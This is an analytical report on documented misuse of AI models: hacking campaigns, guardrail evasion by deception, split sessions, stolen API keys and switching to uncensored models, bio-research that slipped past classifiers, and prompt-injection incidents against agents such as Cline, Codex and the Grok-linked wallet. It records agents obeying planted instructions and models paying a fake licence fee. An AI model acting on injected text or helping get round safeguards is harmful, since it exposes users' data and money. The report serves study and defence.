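| Russian spies, probably the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran parts of the break-ins and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | Emails from at least two makers of drone components, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
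| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software vendors, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one of the thefts | More than a terabyte from one company, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | More than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, and personal data on students and citizens |
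| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organizations, including parties, media outlets and think tanks | Helped write an exploit and build a search engine for personal data | Access to at least 14 of them |

People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic notes that in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step, so the share of work done by the AI is a poor guide to the harm. The AI mainly reduced the time and effort an attack took. One criminal went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

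Anthropic describes what these hackers did in great detail but rarely explains how they got Claude to help, so readers usually can't tell whether they lied, used a jailbreak or met no resistance. The activist got past a different layer of protection by running the campaign for a month on stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use the model), so the requests seemed to come from the keys' rightful owners.

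Guardrails seem to have slowed a weapons group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation tools that don't need Claude, so banning its accounts will not undo the help it got.

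Google's reports suggest that state hackers have become better at getting help from AI models. Google's *AI risk and resilience* says that state-sponsored groups were largely unsuccessful in getting past guardrails in early 2025. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that by that November, hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had all misused Gemini, and that some had posed as students in hacking contests. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a North Korean group that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. But these reports cover different cases, so they show a change in what Google found, not a measured rate.

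The same May report describes what Google believes is the first case of hackers using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the vendor. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped because the code had textbook formatting, extensive teaching notes and an invented severity score. It doesn't think the model was Gemini and names no other. The case is evidence that criminals use AI to find flaws, but it doesn't show whether they had to break a guardrail to do so.

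Criminals also exploit guardrails that refuse too readily. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*, which summarizes a Google report, describes a group that pasted material about biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malware. The group did this so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code.

### Skill and the move to other models

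Anthropic and Cisco Talos draw nearly opposite conclusions about how much a hacker's skill still matters. Anthropic argues that the main difference between state hackers and small criminal groups is now intent, and CyberScoop reported Anthropic's findings as showing that state groups had lost their skill advantage. Talos found that a hacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Beginners produced working tools but could not improve them, while experts built things that surprised the researchers.

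The individual cases fit the Talos account better. The bulk mailer understood email but not programming, and the system's message signing stayed broken throughout the period the logs cover, so Gmail slowed its mail. A Chinese-speaking operator's agent took more than 4,200 actions against live services, including surveillance cameras. It found recordings that anyone could reach without an account, but failed when the operator asked it to take over a server. One of the two undergraduates Anthropic described had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so the pair were hardly beginners.

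Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes how even a criminal with only basic coding skills was able to sell ransomware that AI had written. But much of the difference between this account and Talos's probably comes from which cases each group saw. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which favours hackers who succeeded, while Talos relied on hackers who carelessly exposed their files. Both sets of cases suggest that AI has mostly widened what moderately competent people can do alone.

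Attackers can also switch models when one refuses. One Spanish-speaking operator built an agent to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. When the original model refused, the operator tried at length to persuade it, without success, and then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database containing more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

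That result supports the objection that guardrails add little when a free tool is just as good, at least for attacks on poorly protected apps. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi used ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek and Qwen models that it ran on its own computers, according to Infobae. More generally, OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that an operation may use different models at different stages. When a company bans an account, the activity stops on its own service, but the operation may continue elsewhere.

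But an attacker who switches models can lose a lot of capability if the remaining models are weaker. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models during the period covered by its September report, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful work. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine of the report's roughly 39 weeks because of its June launch and withdrawal, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detected.

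### How far to trust the cases

Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate a rate of misuse from these cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. The share among all malicious users may be different, because people who write malware may be easier to detect than people who ask for help with a phishing email, and people who lie successfully about their intentions may never appear in the sample. If next year's figure is higher, the cause could be more crime or better detection.

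The same is true of the more than 40 networks that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted between February 2024 and October 2025. A network might be a handful of accounts or a large scam business, so even comparing OpenAI's count with Anthropic's would be misleading.

The Talos logs are useful because they come from the hackers' side and cover several companies' products, but they are a biased sample. Careful hackers don't leave prompts on open servers, and someone who gave up after one refusal would have built little for the researchers to find. The finding that most hackers got what they wanted may therefore understate how well guardrails work. The sample may also leave out the most capable attackers. Biasini's advice to companies, "Don't trust model guardrails", is probably right, but it also benefits Cisco, which sells security products.

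Investigators can easily overstate AI's role in a crime when they find it on a criminal's computer. Talos found an operation that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. The operator's servers held many AI conversations, but none linked the AI to the mining tools. The operator mostly used the AI to fix servers and programs.

AI companies have mixed motives for publishing their own failures. A company that reports a disrupted attack advertises its vigilance and the power of its model, but also reveals to customers and regulators that criminals were able to use it. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that most of the influence campaigns it found drew little or no real audience. Those admissions make the rest of its reporting more credible. The outcomes of attacks are harder to check, since a company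 can see what its model produced but often has to rely on the criminal's claims about what happened later.

### Biological and chemical weapons

There is much less evidence of misuse for biological weapons, and no public case is a confirmed attempt to build one. Anthropic described five cases of worrying research in its September report, which it believed to be the first such disclosure by any private company. In all five, working scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

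In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would look for changes that make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, pass more easily between hosts and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude. The platform's developer had added a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The research went ahead despite the block, and Claude later gave editorial help with its results.

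One researcher planned bird flu experiments for several weeks using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. This is the clearest documented case of a guardrail reducing what an attacker could gain without ending the activity, though it is unclear whether the researcher was an attacker.

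The remaining cases required no jailbreak because they fell outside what the classifiers covered. Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one told it to keep the identities of some toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, not to block research on new molecules that might become painkillers.

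Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and most of the scientific detail. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company publishes claims nobody can verify. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic also has a fair reason for secrecy, because naming a scientist who meant no harm could endanger them. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models and evade its controls, but not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

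Evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. They are not among the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's report, and its closest cases are the two on toxins. Jailbroken models have given testers alarming answers about both kinds of weapon, but these tests don't show that anyone has used a model in an actual weapons project.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because a weapons programme might not reveal its purpose in a conversation. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have described their work honestly to an AI model.

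## Evidence that injected instructions are used against real agents

In most of those cases the criminals typed their requests into the model themselves, so the AI company could read them. Evidence of a prompt injection turns up elsewhere, and some of it proves much more than the rest. A hidden instruction found in an email to the hospital clerk's assistant shows only that somebody is trying. If the assistant's records show that it received the instruction, the attack has reached an agent. A loss is confirmed only when money or data is gone and investigators can trace it to the instruction.

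In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send payments. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that the sites caused financial losses, but Zscaler reported no losses outside its own tests, where no real money was at risk. According to its label, an AI system wrote the entry's summary.

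### Planted text on the web

In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Gemini to assess whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

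Much of the rest was not criminal either. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone, apparently as a joke. Others wanted assistants to add context to a summary or recommend their business over its rivals. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make an agent delete every file on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or pranks.

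The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google gave no count, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search missed unusual wording and most social media, and it could not cover private mailboxes, where the clerk's attacker would write.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two criminal campaigns in more detail but doesn't give the number of pages searched. In one, hidden text on a fake documentation site for a piece of programming software told agents that to fix an error they needed to buy a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency. The same attacker had ten code repositories linking to similar sites. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell AI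 models to rank the fake site first.

Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models paid for the fake key, and no others did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake DeBank site in some conditions, but no model did when it could compare it with the real site. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors.

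The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of similar text in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The people at risk would be those who later saw the advertisement, and they might not use AI at all.

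### Attacks that reached coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they routinely read text written by strangers and can run commands. In three cases from 2026, injected instructions or their probable effects appeared beyond the page where someone planted them. The cases involve Cline (an open-source coding agent), a file that the security firm Forever found on a customer's computer, and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud.

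| | Cline, February | Planted file, reported in October | Alibaba Cloud, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Probably the title of a public bug report | An instruction file in the Downloads folder | Error messages from the provider's own service |
| Permissions at stake | Running commands on a system linked to the release process | Installing software and changing the agent's settings | Reading local settings and contacting an outside address |
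| Known reach | About 4,000 downloads of an altered release | One computer | One developer |
| Who noticed | An outside researcher found the flaw, and a security firm found the altered release | Forever, whose software stopped the attack | The developer |

The Cline case had the widest effects. In December 2025 the Cline team set up Claude to answer bug reports on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands. The team had restricted what Claude could change in the project, but Claude's workspace shared stored files with the system that publishes new versions. An intruder could therefore get from the workspace into the publishing system and steal the publishing passwords.

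Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), the security researcher who found the flaw, describes what happened in *Clinejection*. He reported it on January 1, tried several other channels, and went public after 39 days without a useful answer. Cline removed the faulty set-up within half an hour, but someone had probably already used it. Khan had found signs of tampering in Cline's release system from January 31 to February 3, and on February 10 an anonymous emailer told him they held working credentials.

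Cline replaced its credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public library through which it distributes its command-line program. On February 17 somebody used the credential it had left active to publish an altered version that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the LivePI tests. StepSecurity, which monitors npm, detected it 14 minutes later, based on the times in Likhith (2026) and Rizwan. But the altered version stayed up for about eight hours.

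Cline reports that the attacker took no user data. Likhith calls the added instruction malicious, while Rizwan calls it benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Rizwan is right about the immediate damage, but whoever held the credential could have published something much worse. Headlines also overstate the certainty that the intruder got in by injection. Khan considers the bug-report agent the most obvious route, but wrote that the initial route was unclear.

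The file that Forever found is more direct evidence of an injection, though on a much smaller scale. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in the folder where they work. The file Forever found was aimed at OpenAI's Codex and disguised an order to install a malicious package as ordinary engineering guidelines. Nobody knows how it got into the Downloads folder. A website can save such a file there without the user's approval, and operating systems' warnings about downloaded programs don't apply to plain text. Codex ran the attack in more than 90% of attempts in Forever's later laboratory tests, but the field evidence is limited to one computer, where the attack failed.

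Alibaba Cloud's case is unusual because a legitimate company wrote the instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's routine queries began returning a long block of English addressed to his AI agent. It requested his login name, email and internet address, along with the agent's task, instructions and tools. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. There is no sign that any agent complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Telling an agent to trust only familiar services would not have helped, because the message came from the provider's real servers.

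"Skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, could give an attacker far more reach. The security firm AIR found that 925 of them had been taken from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. But Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) presents the figure as part of AIR's demonstration of such takeovers. It doesn't establish who took the skills or whether anyone used them to attack the agents, so the 134,000 agents can't be counted as victims.

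### Money that went missing

The clearest confirmed loss dates from May 2026, when someone took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to xAI's Grok. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker did this without stealing the wallet's key, by using a disguised public message to get Grok to post a reply containing a payment order, which Bankrbot, an automated trading bot, carried out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

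That entry is also AI-generated, so it needs support from other sources. The AI Incident Database lists press reports that agree that the theft happened and give values at either end of the same range. Cryptocurrency transfers also appear on a public ledger, so the evidence doesn't depend on the victim's word.

The attack resembled a jailbreak in that the attacker wrote to Grok as any user could. For Bankrbot it was an injection, because the bot took an outsider's order from text that it trusted. CryptoSlate mostly suggests limits on the bot, including a list of approved recipients, a spending cap and human confirmation.

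It is unclear whether an injection caused a larger, well-documented loss. On June 12 a ChatGPT user asked where to exchange one cryptocurrency token for another, and the answer contained a link to an imitation of the real site. The user connected a wallet, approved unlimited spending, and lost about $2.1 million, according to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026). Hidden text like that on the fake DeBank site could have produced the answer, but so could ordinary manipulation of search results, and Exame reports no evidence of an injection.

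### Tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell tools for this kind of attack, a trend that Underhill (2026) covered in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools that its researchers saw advertised on closed forums. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents, and prices started around $150 a month.

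The calendar generator is the most worrying of the four because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant that summarizes the day's meetings would read it. One sample instructed the agent to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. A sample PDF passed a common malware scan without warnings because its only harmful content was text.

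Advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that anyone has bought the tools or that they work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as the attacker intended, and calls the techniques experimental. Still, the subscription is cheap enough that 50 successful payments of $3 for a fake licence key would cover a month.

### Why confirmed losses may be few

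Researchers can easily demonstrate this weakness, but the total is only one confirmed theft and a handful of contacts. Several explanations fit, and they imply different outcomes as people give agents more access.

Most agents may have too little power to be worth attacking. In the Menlo survey that TechRadar quotes, 33% of consumers had given agents access to web browsers, 29% to cloud storage, 23% to health apps, and fewer still to financial accounts. If 100,000 agents opened the fake documentation page, 15% ran on a model that would pay, and 20% of those had a way to pay, the attacker would collect 3,000 payments, or $9,000. If every agent had a way to pay, the total would be $45,000. The number of visits is invented, and Zscaler's 26 models are not a representative sample of the models people use, but the example shows how permissions limit what an attacker can collect.

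If this explanation is right, losses should rise as agents get more access, even if attacks don't improve. They could rise faster than access does, because stealing data requires an agent with permission both to read it and to send it out. If 20% of agents have each permission and the two are unrelated, 4% have both. If each share doubles to 40%, 16% have both. The Grok theft fits this explanation, since the bot could move a large sum without human approval.

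The attacks may also be too weak. Google found little sophistication, and 22 of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not pay. If weakness is the main reason, wider access alone would make successful attacks more damaging but not more common, and losses would stay fairly low until criminals adopted better techniques. That might not take long, because Google noticed that attackers were not using data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that they lack incentive more than skill.

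The incentive problem may be, as Proofpoint suggests, that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. The ChatGPT user who approved the wrong site lost as much as 700,000 agents would have paid for fake licence keys. Ordinary malware also still works against people who use agents. On October 29, 2026, an attacker distributed a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension that gave them access to developers' machines. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it was available to users of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. The Cline attacker reached a similar number by a much more complicated method.

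Agents can also spread ordinary malware without an injection, if an attacker poisons a software package that they install. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) cites an estimate by Bloom Security that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them.

If injections are rare because criminals have easier methods, they should stay rare for a while as agents gain more access, then spread quickly once robbing an agent becomes easier than fooling its owner. Ready-made tools would make that happen sooner. Some of the new thefts would replace thefts by phishing, so total crime would rise by less than the number of injections.

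Finally, victims may not know they were attacked. Somebody who finds a $3 charge for a licence key may assume that the agent needed one. If an instruction deletes itself, or an agent saves it to memory weeks before acting on it, an investigator may find a theft but no cause. The known cases support this worry, because most were discovered through unusually visible evidence: a public ledger, a public software library that security firms monitor, or an error message that a curious developer read. An assistant that leaks letters from a private mailbox leaves no comparably visible evidence.

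In that case the confirmed total is a poor guide to the true one, and wider access could increase losses for some time before reported losses rose. Reports would jump once companies started keeping and checking records of what their agents had read, and some of the cases they found would be old. Large thefts of money are harder to miss, so any hidden losses are more likely to be stolen data and small payments.
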